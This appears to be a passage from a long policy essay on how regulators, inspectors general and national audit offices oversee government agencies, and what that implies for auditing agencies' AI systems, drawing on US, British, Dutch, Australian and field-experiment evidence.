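Even so, the threat of fines probably contributed to the doubling of the hazardous-waste figure in five years. Siegel, who directed a group that monitors military clean-ups, suggests that managers of federal facilities find it hard to get money for environmental work without a clear legal threat. An audit from before the Act fits this explanation. In GAO's *Federal Facilities' Compliance With the Clean Water Act* (1989), auditors found 30 of 150 major federal facilities in breach, twice the rate elsewhere, mostly because the facilities gave the problem low priority. If Siegel's explanation is right, a possible fine helps managers argue for money to fix problems. Fines would then make compliance politically easier as well as making violations more expensive, so even modest fines could be useful.

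### States and citizens as enforcers

The clean-up of Hanford, in Washington State, has tested a state's power over a federal agency for decades. The federal government made plutonium for nuclear weapons there and left about 56 million gallons of radioactive and chemical waste in 177 underground tanks. In 1989 the state, the EPA and the Department of Energy signed an agreement that set clean-up deadlines. The department missed many of them, and the state sued in 2008, which led to a court-approved decree with new deadlines in 2010. The Spokesman-Review reported that the state proposed new talks because the department clearly could not meet those deadlines either. Mediated negotiations began in 2020.

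The result took effect in January 2025, after a federal court approved changes to the decree. The Department of Energy must now empty 22 tanks in one part of the site by 2040, according to the Washington State Department of Ecology's *State of Washington, federal agencies finalize agreement* (2025). Crews had emptied 24 tanks across the whole site by August 2026, according to Seattle DJC's *Hanford completes 24th tank waste retrieval*. That is slow progress for a 37-year-old agreement. But a court order can't provide money that Congress hasn't appropriated, and the Department of Ecology's *Cleanup Catchup* (2025) estimated that meeting the deadlines would take $6.15 billion in 2026 alone. Still, the agreement has kept the Department of Energy negotiating under many administrations, and a judge must approve any changes to the decree.

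For more than 20 years, Washington State's inspectors could look up the Department of Energy's Hanford data directly. The department then restricted their access, and in 2020 the state fined it $1.065 million for doing so. In the eventual settlement, the department agreed to build an online store of the documents that inspectors need, according to 610 KONA's *After 4 Years, an Important Hanford-Related Agreement is Settled*. An overseer that depends on an agency's logs of what its AI agents did would need a similar power to penalize the agency for restricting access.

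Hawaii went further and ordered the Navy to suspend operations at a fuel storage site. In November 2021 fuel from the site, Red Hill, which sits above an aquifer, got into a water system serving about 93,000 people. On 6 December the state's health department issued an emergency order telling the Navy to halt operations there and prepare to drain the tanks. The Navy contested the order, and the federal government went to court over it. In March 2022 the Defense Secretary, Lloyd Austin, announced that the site would close for good, and by early 2024 a military task force had removed nearly all the fuel. The order probably was not enough on its own to close the site, since military families were among those who fell ill and Hawaii's members of Congress were furious. But it shifted the burden from the Navy's critics to the Navy, which had to justify restarting the site.

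Citizens can sue federal agencies under most environmental laws, although usually not over a violation that the EPA is already pursuing diligently. In 2007 environmental groups sued the federal Maritime Administration over toxic paint flaking off retired ships in Suisun Bay, California. The state's water regulator joined them, and in a 2010 settlement the Maritime Administration promised to remove 57 ships by 2017, which it did. This result required plaintiffs whom the President could not order to drop the case, but it did not require a fine.

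### When the agency goes to Congress

Even after an agency loses in court, Congress can change the law to let it proceed. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) had nearly finished the Tellico Dam when opponents sued to protect the snail darter, a small endangered fish. The Supreme Court stopped the dam in 1978. Congress then created a committee of senior officials that could exempt projects from the Endangered Species Act, but in January 1979 it unanimously refused to exempt Tellico. Later that year, the dam's supporters in Congress attached an exemption to a spending bill, President Carter signed it, and the TVA filled the reservoir.

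The TVA's dispute with the EPA also showed that an EPA order may have little force without a court ruling to support it. The EPA concluded that the TVA had carried out 14 projects at nine coal-fired power plants without the required permits, and ordered costly remedies. The TVA refused to comply. The EPA believed that it could not sue, so it had its own appeals board reconsider the order, as Judge Tjoflat recounts in *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Whitman*. In 2003 the appeals court held that the TVA could ignore the order unless the EPA first proved the violations in a federal trial court.

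Few agencies have supporters as committed as those of the Tennessee Valley Authority, but its Tellico Dam was in one region. An AI system that processes benefits or tax returns nationwide may have supporters in every district that saves money from it. An overseer can't prevent a legislature from changing the law, but it can publish its findings early so that legislators know about the harm before they vote on an exemption.

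### Censure in Britain and fines on the US Postal Service

In Britain, workplace-safety law binds the Crown, which includes government departments, but the safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), can't prosecute the Crown for breaking it. Instead, the HSE calls in a senior official, presents its evidence and formally records that it would have expected a conviction. It censured the Ministry of Defence this way in 2016, after three army reservists died on a special-forces selection march in 2013.

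A Crown censure carries no fine or order, but it puts a finding against a named department on the public record, and the regulator must gather evidence to roughly the standard needed for a prosecution. Its deterrent effect is doubtful, since the Ministry of Defence has received several. A similar censure for AI would be easy to introduce and might embarrass a department that cares about its reputation, but it would do little to restrain one whose ministers are proud of the system.

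Until 1998, federal safety inspectors could visit US post offices but could not fine the Postal Service. The Postal Employees Safety Enhancement Act then made it subject to the same workplace-safety rules and fines as private employers. The Postal Service was a good candidate for fines because, unlike a tax or benefits agency, it gets most of its money from selling postage, so a fine comes out of money it has to earn.

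## Inspectors general: investigators inside the agency

The rule that keeps the EPA from suing the Air Force hardly affects inspectors general, who cannot fine an agency or take it to court anyway. Their advantage is that they already work inside the agency. Congress created a dozen of these offices in the Inspector General Act of 1978, a few years after the Watergate scandal, and has added many more since. The Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency (CIGIE) trains their staff and handles complaints about the inspectors themselves. According to its *Annual Report to the President and Congress*, more than 70 offices employed about 13,800 people in the 2025 fiscal year, on a combined budget of roughly $3.9 billion.

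### What the law gives an inspector

The President nominates 36 of the inspectors general and the Senate confirms them. Agency heads appoint most of the others. The law requires the President to choose "solely on the basis of integrity and demonstrated ability" (Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, 2025). This is intended to produce independent and nonpartisan officials, according to *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government*, a primer for Congress (Wilhelm, 2023).

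Inspectors have a right to see the agency's records, and they can subpoena documents from outsiders such as contractors. Subpoenas could be especially useful for AI, because the vendor often holds the training data and test results. No agency official may stop an inspector from opening an investigation or issuing a subpoena, according to NOTUS's *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’*, with narrow exceptions. The heads of a few departments, including Defense and Homeland Security, can block an inspector's work on grounds such as national security, but they have to tell Congress.

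Every six months, the inspector general sends the agency's head a report on the office's findings and any earlier recommendations the agency has not carried out. The head may not edit the report, and has 30 days to send it to Congress and another 60 to publish it. Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* (2026) sets out this timetable. If the inspector general warns of an especially serious problem, the head must pass the warning to Congress within seven days.

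An inspector can only recommend that an agency change or suspend a system. But an inspector's work can have consequences for individual officials, unlike a fine on an agency. After the inspector at the bank regulator, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, examined how five senior officials had behaved in a workplace harassment scandal, all five left the agency. Across the government, inspectors' findings led to 3,091 personnel actions in the 2025 fiscal year. However, the examples in the council's report involve bribery, theft and harassment, and an official who buys a bad scoring model and ignores complaints about it has probably committed no offence.

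Inspectors general have little protection from dismissal. The President may dismiss one for any reason, but must give Congress 30 days' notice and, since 2022, detailed reasons specific to the case.

### From an audit to a closed recommendation

When an inspector recommends a change, the agency must formally decide how to respond. If the two sides agree on a plan, the inspector marks the recommendation as resolved, but it stays open until the agency supplies evidence that it has carried out the plan.

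The Small Business Administration (SBA), which lends to small firms and disaster victims, went through all of these steps over its "desktop" method of estimating disaster damage without first visiting the property. Its inspector general audited the method in 2019 and recommended changes. The SBA acted on them, and the inspector closed the recommendations. Years later the inspector's staff went back to see whether the changes were real, in what the office calls a verification inspection. They found that the SBA had taken corrective action, according to SBA OIG's *SBA’s Desktop Loss Verification Process*. ("OIG" stands for office of inspector general.)

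The follow-up check is the most useful step for overseeing AI, because an agency can satisfy an auditor with a new written procedure and later stop following it, or a vendor can replace the model that the procedure was written for. But in the SBA's case, the follow-up came more than five years after the audit, and few AI systems stay the same for that long.

Some recommendations stall much earlier. The Agriculture Department's inspector general found $548 million in grant costs without adequate supporting evidence and made four recommendations. By the time of the council's annual report, the inspector general and the department had reached a decision on only two of them.

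### Savings on paper

The council puts the inspectors' "potential savings" for the 2025 fiscal year at $65.6 billion, or about $17 for every dollar spent on their offices. About $45 billion of that comes from audit recommendations, which save money only if agencies act on them. The Agriculture Department's unsupported costs are also hard to count as savings, because a grant with missing receipts may still have paid for what it was supposed to.

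The other $20.6 billion comes from investigations and is more reliable. That is about $5 for each dollar of the inspectors' budget. It still includes money that people owe but have not paid, and inspectors share the credit with prosecutors and other agencies. But the government would need to collect only about a fifth of it to cover the inspectors' entire budget, so they plausibly pay for themselves even if a seventeenfold return is implausible.

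Politicians still cite potential savings, the larger figure. A report from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee compared the potential savings that 19 dismissed inspectors had identified with the $150 billion that Elon Musk projected in April 2025 for his cost-cutting team, the Department of Government Efficiency. The inspectors' total was $25 billion higher, but both figures are hoped-for savings.

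Judging audits by their dollar value can also make audits of AI look worthless. Oversight.gov, the council's public website, lists a dollar value beside each open recommendation. For a 2025 audit of the AI that helps the IRS choose which tax returns to examine, the site lists $0 in questioned costs and $0 in funds the agency could put to better use. A model that picks the wrong taxpayers can put them through months of worry and leave them with accountants' fees, but sparing them that harm doesn't count as a saving to the government.

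The number of recommendations still open would be a better guide to whether agencies act on them. The headline results in the council's annual report don't include it, and the listings for individual audits can be confusing. For example, the entry for *IRS Could Leverage Examination Results*, an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which oversees the IRS, lists three recommendations but six still open. Perhaps someone counted the parts of each recommendation separately, but a citizen would struggle to tell from the entry whether the IRS had fixed its model.

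### The dismissals of January 2025

On 24 January 2025, four days into his second term, President Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general without explanation or proper notice to Congress, according to American Oversight's *Trump's Illegal Firing of Inspectors General*. He later dismissed others, and counts of the total range up to nearly 20. The Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that studies the federal workforce, says that 11 of the 13 inspectors general in Cabinet departments lost their jobs. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, calculates that Trump has removed more inspectors general than all other presidents combined.

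Public Citizen also links several of the removals to critical reports. The clearest case is Paul Martin, the inspector general for the US Agency for International Development, whom Trump dismissed the day after Martin's office warned about the effects of dismantling the agency. But critical reports cannot easily explain why Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general from very different departments in one night. People outside the White House can say little about his motives because he did not provide the explanation that the law requires.

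Eight of the inspectors sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that their dismissals were unlawful, but she declined to reinstate them because, she reasoned, the President could send Congress the required notice, wait 30 days and dismiss them again.

This reading of the law is sensible, but it makes the law a weak safeguard. A president who ignores the notice rule gets the same result as one who follows it, only sooner. Congress could strengthen the law by allowing dismissal only for stated causes, if the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, on the President's power to remove officials, permits this.

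Filling the posts has been slow. Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), another advocacy group, reported the vacancies in *By leaving over 55% of presidentially appointed IG posts vacant*. Some of the new inspectors general came from the leadership they now oversee. Cheryl Mason, the new inspector general at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), had been a senior adviser to the department's secretary, Doug Collins.

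Employees told NOTUS, a news outlet, that Mason cut sections on the loss of primary care doctors from a report, delayed reports on the department's electronic health records, and stopped issuing early public alerts after Collins's office complained that they distracted senior staff. Most spoke anonymously, and some may resent a new boss. But Mason confirmed ending the alerts, which she called burdensome and ineffective. She also confirmed that her office now briefs the congressional committees only when it releases a report, and only if they ask. She said she hears the department's concerns but she alone makes the final decisions.

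Such alerts would be valuable when an agency uses an AI system, because a full audit can take more than a year and a model that wrongly rejects claims can do a lot of harm in that time.

Other inspectors have had trouble getting records. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) delayed or refused its inspector's requests more than 20 times in six months of 2025, sometimes citing "management preference". At the Education Department, the acting inspector, René Rocque, complained to the secretary about unreasonable denials and delays, and was out of the post soon afterwards. An inspector's strongest power, the legal right to see everything, therefore depends in practice on whether anyone will make the agency honour it.

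### Fewer people and fewer reports

By the end of May 2026, inspectors general in Cabinet departments had on average 19% fewer staff than in December 2024, counting small and large offices equally. The administration had not expected staffing to fall that far until the end of fiscal year 2027. Across all inspectors' offices, the fall was about 12%, according to a March 2026 Public Citizen report described in Government Executive (2026). Congress has not cut the inspectors' funding on average since 2024, so the decline is probably due more to departing staff not being replaced than to smaller appropriations.

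In the first half of the 2026 fiscal year, Cabinet inspectors also issued 15% fewer audit reports and 25% fewer investigative reports on average than in 2020 to 2024. The Education Department's inspector issued 66% fewer audits, but two departments' inspectors issued more than before.

The Partnership for Public Service acknowledges that it counted reports without judging them, and that one report may cover a whole national program and another a single building. A bigger problem is that the government shut down for 43 days in October and November 2025, almost a quarter of the 182-day period. The Partnership blames the shutdown for some of the delay in publishing the inspectors' six-monthly reports, but does not adjust the counts of audits and investigations for it. The effect is hard to estimate because some inspectors' staff work through shutdowns, but it could account for a good part of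 a 15% fall.

It is less likely to account for the pattern among departments. The three offices that lost the largest shares of their staff also had the three steepest falls in investigative reports:

| Department | Fall in inspector's staff | Fall in investigative reports |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | 31% | 55% |
| Education | 28% | 54% |
| Housing and Urban Development | 25% | 59% |

The number is small, at three offices, because the law requires some audits while most investigations are optional, so a shrinking office drops investigations first.

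The council's yearly totals, which cover every office and stop before the shutdown, also show a decline in investigations. Inspectors closed 20,968 investigations in the 2024 fiscal year, according to CIGIE's *Annual Report to the President and Congress* (2025), and 15,916 in the next, a drop of 24%. Audits, inspections and evaluations fell by only 2%, from 2,042 to 1,999. Successful prosecutions rose from 3,675 to 3,957, but a prosecution often ends years after the investigation began, so if investigators open fewer cases now, convictions will fall later.

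### The dispute over the inspectors' council

In September 2025 OMB, the White House budget office, decided not to release any money to the council for the new fiscal year. The council's money comes mainly from its members, who each pay in a share of their own budgets, and it had plenty in its account. But a federal body generally can't spend money it already has until OMB releases it. The Daily Herald's *Trump administration moves to defund inspector general watchdog group* reports that Tammy Hull, then the council's acting chair, warned Congress that closing the council would end shared services built up over 17 years, including training, peer reviews of inspectors' work, and Oversight.gov.

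The council survived, but by the following spring it was responding to other criticism. GAO's *Inspectors General Integrity Committee* (2026), released in June, examined the council's committee that investigates complaints against inspectors general and their senior staff. From October 2020 to March 2025, the committee received 16,245 complaints. A program manager passed 460 of them on for review, and the committee completed 15 investigations. A lawyer was supposed to check the complaints the manager set aside as frivolous, but the committee's chair dropped that check in January 2021, and no one recorded the decision.

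GAO estimated that 24% of cases met every deadline for opening and review. In about half of the cases that missed a deadline, a representative of the Justice Department or of the Office of Special Counsel, which protects whistleblowers, had taken too long to decide who should handle the complaint, so the committee was not the only one at fault. The law limits the committee's investigations to 150 days, but the five that GAO examined took between 427 and 1,246 days. GAO did not choose those five at random, but they were a third of all completed investigations, which is enough to worry about. The committee had three full-time staff.

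GAO made eight recommendations to repair the process, and the council accepted them. House Republicans wanted more, and leaders of the House Oversight Committee wrote to Mason, who by then also chaired the council, about what they called significant failures (*Comer, Sessions, Higgins, Biggs Continue Oversight of CIGIE Following GAO Report*, 2026). Later in July, supporters of a bill to abolish the council and move some of its work to OMB cited the GAO findings (Newhouse, *Inspector general group would be axed under new House GOP bill*, 2026). A group of nonprofits opposed the bill in CREW's *Letter in opposition to H.R. 9725* (2026).

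The Republicans are right that an inspector who abuses the job should not wait three years for a verdict. But the bill would give part of the council's work to OMB, the White House office that tried to cut off the council's funding, and nothing in GAO's findings suggests that OMB would handle complaints faster. More staff and an effective deadline would more directly address the faults GAO found.

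In September 2026, a panel of the council's former leaders also recommended several reforms to it. *Inspectors general are facing an identity crisis* (Newhouse, 2026) presents them as a way to preserve inspectors' independence. Eichenthal, Lang and Feldman (2026) want inspectors to involve the public, help agencies run well, protect the integrity of elections, and pay more attention to outcomes than to outputs. The focus on outcomes would suit AI audits, which do badly when judged in dollars. An inspector could report, for example, how many claimants got their money after an agency corrected a model. Eichenthal and colleagues also count more than 170 similar offices in state and local governments. These offices matter because states run unemployment insurance and much of the benefits system, and the President can't dismiss state and local inspectors.

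### The argument for presidential control

The best argument for the President's side is that the President answers to voters, while inspectors are unelected members of the executive branch. If the President can't readily remove an inspector who is biased or bad at the job, the main check is a committee of other inspectors with the record that GAO described. William Barr argued similarly in the 1989 Air Force dispute, insisting that the President must have the final say when two agencies disagree.

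Some of the new inspectors also make a practical argument. Brian Harrison, the acting inspector at the Department of Housing and Urban Development, told staff that Congress meant inspectors to be "the strong right arm of the secretary". Mason says her work is "not about 'gotcha'". The argument has some merit, because a secretary who trusts the inspector may hear about a faulty system early and fix it without a dispute.

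But an inspector who can only recommend changes needs publicity, or the threat of it, to get an agency to act. Employees say Mason asked whether they could take some concerns to the department's leaders without publishing them. If the leaders then did nothing, neither Congress nor the people affected would know. Mark Greenblatt, whom Trump dismissed as the Interior Department's inspector general, compared inspectors to umpires and said the administration had made the umpire "part of your team".

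The constitutional argument is also weaker than it seems. The 1978 Act already let the President dismiss any inspector general for any reason. The law added only a duty to tell Congress the reason in advance, and it's hard to see how explaining a decision would make a president less answerable to voters.

### What inspectors have found on AI

Most AI audits so far concern records and procedures more than a model's effects on people. In *Governance Efforts Should Be Accelerated* (November 2024), TIGTA recommended that the IRS use network logs to find out which outside AI tools staff were using and block further access, so that nobody accidentally disclosed taxpayers' information. It also recommended that the IRS speed up its new system for governing AI. The IRS agreed to both recommendations.

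The IRS has since written rules that make its chief data and analytics officer responsible for keeping a published list of the agency's AI uses and arranging independent reviews of every high-impact use. The federal government calls AI high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with legal, material, binding or significant effects on people's rights or safety.

In September 2026 TIGTA reported on whether the IRS had evidence that staff had tested the quality of the data behind five AI uses. The IRS had documents describing the tests for one use and none for the other four, according to *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026). Managers said that they had done the checks but had not made it a priority to write them down or standardise them.

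They may well be telling the truth, and five cases out of hundreds are too few to show how common the problem is. But without a record, neither an auditor nor the next employee who has to maintain the model can distinguish a careful test from a cursory one. The IRS agreed to standardise and document its checks, and said it had already done so. It also promised to complete impact assessments by November 2026 for high-impact AI already in use, which means some of these systems had been running without a finished assessment.

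The inspector general of the Small Business Administration (SBA) found that the agency had no complete AI strategy, no policy on generative AI, and an AI governance board that had never met. In January 2026, the SBA had signed a $300,000 contract with Palantir, a data-analysis company, for a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans. The SBA left the pilot's model off its AI inventory, and its managers told the inspector general that the model was not high-impact, even though it might flag people's loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed, according to *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026).

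The high-impact label determines which safeguards apply, and the SBA, which would have to pay for them, decided for itself whether it needed them. It accepted all six of the inspector's recommendations, including one to develop a better process for identifying high-impact uses, but this does not commit it to reclassifying this model. The inspector will close the recommendations once the SBA supplies evidence. Meanwhile, the agency has expanded its work with Palantir.

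The audit of facial recognition at airports took longer and gave the public less information. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), part of DHS, compares a live photograph of each passenger with the one on their identity document. In November 2024, Senator Jeff Merkley asked the department's inspector general, Joseph Cuffari, to examine the practice. Cuffari's office announced an audit of TSA's identity and biometric technology on 21 January 2025 (DHS OIG, 2025). The published summary, dated September 2026, reports a "significant weakness" in how well the technology protects passengers' privacy. The details are classified, so travellers cannot find out what the weakness is or judge whether TSA has fixed it. Millions of them use the system, according to Cope and Ladun (2026) in *DHS Inspector General Finds That TSA is Not Properly Safeguarding Passenger Facial Recognition Data*.

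Secrecy can also hinder an inspector general's work. In a separate review, Cuffari's staff posed as attackers to test TSA's security, and the department restricted who could see the results. Cuffari wrote that his office had been unable to discuss the project properly with TSA since September 2025. In March 2026 he told the agency's acting head that he had received nothing, "written or oral", about any action on his recommendations. The letters became public because CBS News obtained them for its report *A security warning, buried*.

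## National audit offices and what experiments show about audits

A national audit office can reach an audience more easily than an inspector general can because it works for the legislature. Its reports go directly to the people who write an agency's laws and vote on its budget.

In the United States, the national audit office is GAO, which Congress created in 1921. Its head, the Comptroller General, serves a single 15-year term that only Congress can end early, so a president can't abruptly dismiss GAO's leadership the way President Trump dismissed the inspectors general. But the president chooses the nominee, and the post can stay vacant for a long time. An acting Comptroller General signed GAO's annual report in January 2026, and GAO still had an acting head that November.

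GAO's independence from the President also limits its powers. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws, and it struck down an arrangement that let the Comptroller General dictate budget cuts. Ordering a department to switch off an AI system looks like the same kind of act, so Congress probably couldn't give GAO that power.

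GAO has a legal right to agencies' records and can sue for them. This right is weaker than it sounds. In 2002 a federal judge dismissed GAO's suit for records of Vice President Cheney's energy task force, although Congress restated the right to sue in 2017. GAO also has less freedom than an inspector general to choose its subjects. According to its *Performance and Accountability Report* for the 2025 fiscal year, 96% of the resources it spent on audits and similar work went to subjects that Congress had requested or required. Such subjects have included Homeland Security's AI inventory, but GAO is unlikely to audit an AI system that no legislator has heard of.

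### How often agencies do what GAO recommends

By the end of fiscal year 2025, agencies had carried out 77% of the recommendations GAO had made five years earlier, a little short of its 80% target. The 2024 figure was 70%, but GAO had then given agencies four years instead of five, so the extra year may account for the whole increase. The drop in 2024 was real, since the four-year rate had been between 75% and 77% from 2020 to 2023. GAO attributes the slower progress to problems that have become more complex and often involve several agencies.

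Three-quarters is a high rate for an office that can't order agencies to act. It doesn't show how much change GAO caused, though, because agencies would have made some of the improvements anyway, and auditors may avoid recommending changes that an agency is sure to refuse. The rate also counts a new procedure manual the same as a change that affects thousands of people. And in five years, an agency may have replaced the AI system that a recommendation was about.

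GAO is stricter than the inspectors general about claiming savings. It counts a financial benefit only after an agency or Congress has largely completed the action that produces it. By that standard, it claimed $62.7 billion for 2025, or about $68 for each dollar of its budget. GAO still decides how much of the credit belongs to its own work.

When an agency refuses, GAO's main recourse is Congress. Since 2000, GAO has made more than 1,150 recommendations to Congress. Nearly 80% are closed, although a recommendation can close without being adopted, and GAO listed 277 as open in April 2026. Committees are also giving GAO fewer chances to make its case in public. Its senior officials testified 72 times in fiscal year 2022, 46 in 2025 and 47 in 2026. GAO partly attributes the 2025 drop to committees holding fewer hearings.

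### The body-camera refusal

In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security rejected the most intrusive of GAO's seven recommendations about immigration officers' body cameras. GAO's *Federal Law Enforcement* covers two of the department's agencies, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection (CBP). It reports that both had outdated plans for the cameras and that most of their offices had no guidance on using them in their own kind of work. Staff at six of ten locations were unsure when they had to record. KSL's *ICE rejects suggestion that its officers wear body cameras that automatically activate* describes one ICE office where staff had finished their training but were so uncertain that they had not started using the cameras.

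CBP's cameras start recording automatically when an officer draws a gun or turns on emergency lights. ICE officers must press a button. GAO recommended that ICE add controls such as automatic activation, but the department refused. It argued that cameras could switch on by accident during routine movement, and could record informants, victims or people at a protest, as Walker (2026) reports in *ICE says no to automatic body-cams*.

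Accidentally recording a conversation with an informant is a fair concern, but it is unlikely when an officer has just drawn a gun. The department didn't name any setting in which automatic activation would be acceptable, or offer another way to catch missed recordings. *ICE’s Body Cameras Have an Off Switch* (Manríquez, 2026) reports that ICE uses the same vendor's cameras as CBP, and that the department's own researchers had tested the automatic feature and found that it met expectations. ICE officials had also told the auditors that supervisors could not reasonably confirm that every officer had switched on a camera. From the start of its camera programme to September 2025, ICE issued no written reprimands for breaking the rules.

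The department asked GAO to close the recommendation. GAO refused, so the recommendation stays on the public list, but GAO can do little else. The Democratic members of Congress who had requested the review were in the minority and could not force the department to act either.

If the department carries out the other six recommendations, it will have adopted six of the seven, or 86%, which is better than the government-wide rate. But those six mostly concern plans, guidance and measures of performance. The seventh would have stopped officers from deciding whether to make recordings that might expose their own conduct. The same disagreement could easily arise over AI agents. If staff can choose whether an agent keeps a log, there may be no log of the cases an auditor most needs to see.

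### Nine algorithms in the Netherlands

The Netherlands Court of Audit, the national audit office, had to write its own test before it could audit the government's algorithms, because the government had no list of basic requirements for them. It developed the requirements with the agencies and presented them in *Understanding algorithms* (2021). They cover who is responsible for an algorithm, how well the agency controls the model and its data, privacy, ethics, and ordinary computer security.

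For *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), the Netherlands Court of Audit then applied the list to nine algorithms in use at nine organisations. It chose the algorithms for their effect on citizens, their risk, and their spread across different areas of government. Three met every requirement: one that decides whether drivers are medically fit, one that matches traffic fines to number plates, and one that checks benefit payments. The other six fell short. The police did not check their crime-forecasting system for bias. The office responsible for identity data could not independently verify that its algorithm judged passport photographs correctly, which could lead to discrimination. That office and the migration service had outsourced their algorithms without agreeing with the suppliers who was responsible for what. Six of the nine organisations did not know which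 of their staff had access to the algorithm and its data.

Because the auditors picked riskier systems, the two-thirds failure rate is weak evidence about Dutch algorithms in general. The six algorithms that failed were also not necessarily treating people wrongly. An agency that never checks for bias may have a fair model, but neither the agency nor the auditors can tell whether it does.

The minister responsible for digital government promised immediate action, and the report went to both houses of parliament. The police and the migration service, the agencies with the most coercive powers, were less receptive. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) called their response "particularly worrying" and asked the responsible minister to intervene. The auditors also warned that switching off an algorithm is not a complete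 solution. After the Social Insurance Bank stopped using an algorithm that assessed applications for personal care budgets, its staff had more manual work and fewer warnings of possible misuse.

A wider review two years later suggests that agencies did not widely adopt the lessons. *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (DutchNews.nl, 2024) reports that the Dutch government was using or had tested 433 AI systems by October 2024, and had not properly assessed the risks of about half of them. Only 5% appeared in the official register of algorithms. The review did not re-inspect the original nine, so it can't show whether those agencies fixed their faults.

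### The Australian tax office

In February 2025, the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) published a report on how the Australian Taxation Office manages all its AI. The auditors assessed whether the tax office had effective governance, had effective arrangements for designing and deploying models, and monitored and evaluated them. They read emails and other internal records, met staff, watched demonstrations of the systems and analysed selected models. They looked most closely at 14 models that the tax office had put into use between July 2023 and May 2024, and at those it uses to assess claims for work expenses.

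The auditors rated the tax office "partly effective" on all three criteria. It had 43 models of its own in use, and about 32 of them (74%) did not have the completed ethics assessments that its own rules required. The auditors found no evidence that it was monitoring the performance of the 14 newer models over time. It also did not track centrally well enough where it was using AI, so its managers could not govern all of it properly. None of the 43 models made fully automated decisions, which limits the harm, but staff still relied on scores that nobody was regularly checking.

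The tax office agreed to all seven recommendations, including one to finish the missing assessments. It made some changes during the audit. It set up a data and analytics committee in September 2024 and made its chief data officer accountable for AI two months later, although a new government policy required every agency to name such an official. Other plans were delayed, with an AI policy due in 2024 moved to December 2025 and a system for monitoring all the models not due until December 2026. ANAO has since listed *Data governance in the Australian Taxation Office* as a possible future audit, but the listing is not a follow-up on the seven recommendations.

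The audit cost about A$893,000, and 56 Australian government bodies reported using AI. Auditing each of them at that price would cost about A$50 million, though later audits would presumably be cheaper. This audit was mostly about management. Its report shows that the paperwork was incomplete, but not how often the models picked out the wrong people. The Auditor-General, Caralee McLiesh, wrote that her office was still developing the ability to do more technical audits and test how AI tools operate in practice.

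### What makes an audit change behaviour

The Dutch and Australian reports cannot show how much difference the auditors made, because nobody knows what the agencies would have done without them. Economists have measured the effect of audits on roads, town halls and factories by randomly assigning who faces which kind of audit.

In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), Benjamin Olken studied 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to build a road with money from a national programme. A randomly chosen group of villages learned before construction that government auditors would definitely check their project. The other villages had about a 4% chance of an audit. Engineers later dug samples out of the finished roads to estimate the materials used, and Olken combined these estimates with local prices and wages to work out what each road should have cost. In villages without the guaranteed audit,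 about 28% of the money the village said it had spent was missing. Guaranteeing an audit cut this by about eight percentage points.

Fear of detection accounted for much of the audits' effect, since village officials knew about the audit before they had spent the money. They may also have feared embarrassment, because the auditors presented their findings at open village meetings. But the audits prevented less than half of the losses. One explanation is that auditors tended to find procedural faults, which rarely prove theft. Relatives of the people running the project were also more likely to get jobs building the road in the audited villages, so officials may have switched to a favour that auditors weren't counting. Inviting more villagers to the meetings had little effect on average.

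In 2003, Brazil's federal government began selecting municipalities by public lottery and auditing how they had spent federal money. *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (2008), by Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan, covers 373 municipalities whose mayors could stand for re-election in 2004, and compares those audited before the vote with those audited after it. For mayors with two corruption violations, an audit published before the election reduced the chance of winning by about seven percentage points, or about 11 points where a local radio station could broadcast the findings.

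*Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (2018), which Ferraz and Finan wrote with Eric Avis, compared municipalities that the lottery had already picked once with others facing their first audit. A past audit reduced later corruption by 8% and increased the chance of later legal action, such as a police operation or a conviction, by 20%. In their model of how mayors decide, most of the improvement comes from fear of prosecution and other consequences outside elections, and voters play a smaller part. The 8% figure comes directly from comparing randomly selected municipalities, whereas this explanation depends on the model's assumptions. The study also measures only the corruption that auditors found, so some mayors may have become better at hiding it.

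In both countries, the auditors worked for the national executive and were checking a lower level of government. A village head or small-town mayor has little chance of getting the president to call off an audit. A Cabinet secretary who dislikes a GAO report is far better connected. The experiments are good evidence that audits can work, but a legislature's auditor would probably achieve less against a national department.

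The third setting involved private companies in the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain polluting factories had to choose and pay an outside auditor to measure their emissions. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied this system in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in smoke, when the true figure was 59%. The researchers tested an alternative in a two-year trial of 473 factories. For about half of them, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid these auditors more for accurate readings.

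These auditors were 80% less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it was over. The factories then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the wide differences between factories. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest ones. The researchers changed several things together, so the trial can't fully separate the effect of random assignment from that of the pay or the repeat measurements. But it shows that the auditors could already measure pollution and had lacked a reason to report it honestly.

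Extra inspections by the state's own regulator did much less. In a separate experiment, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the same four economists doubled the inspection rate for a random group of factories, and compliance rose only slightly. Inspectors found fewer extreme polluters on the added visits, which were assigned at random, than on the visits they chose themselves. A small office that audits AI may likewise do better to follow up complaints and odd results than to spread its visits evenly.

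### Why an unlawful decision is harder to audit than a road

An engineer can measure a road without knowing anything about the people who built it. An auditor checking whether an agency unlawfully refused someone a benefit has to reopen the file, establish what the facts were at the time, and apply rules that often leave room for judgment, so two competent officials may still disagree.

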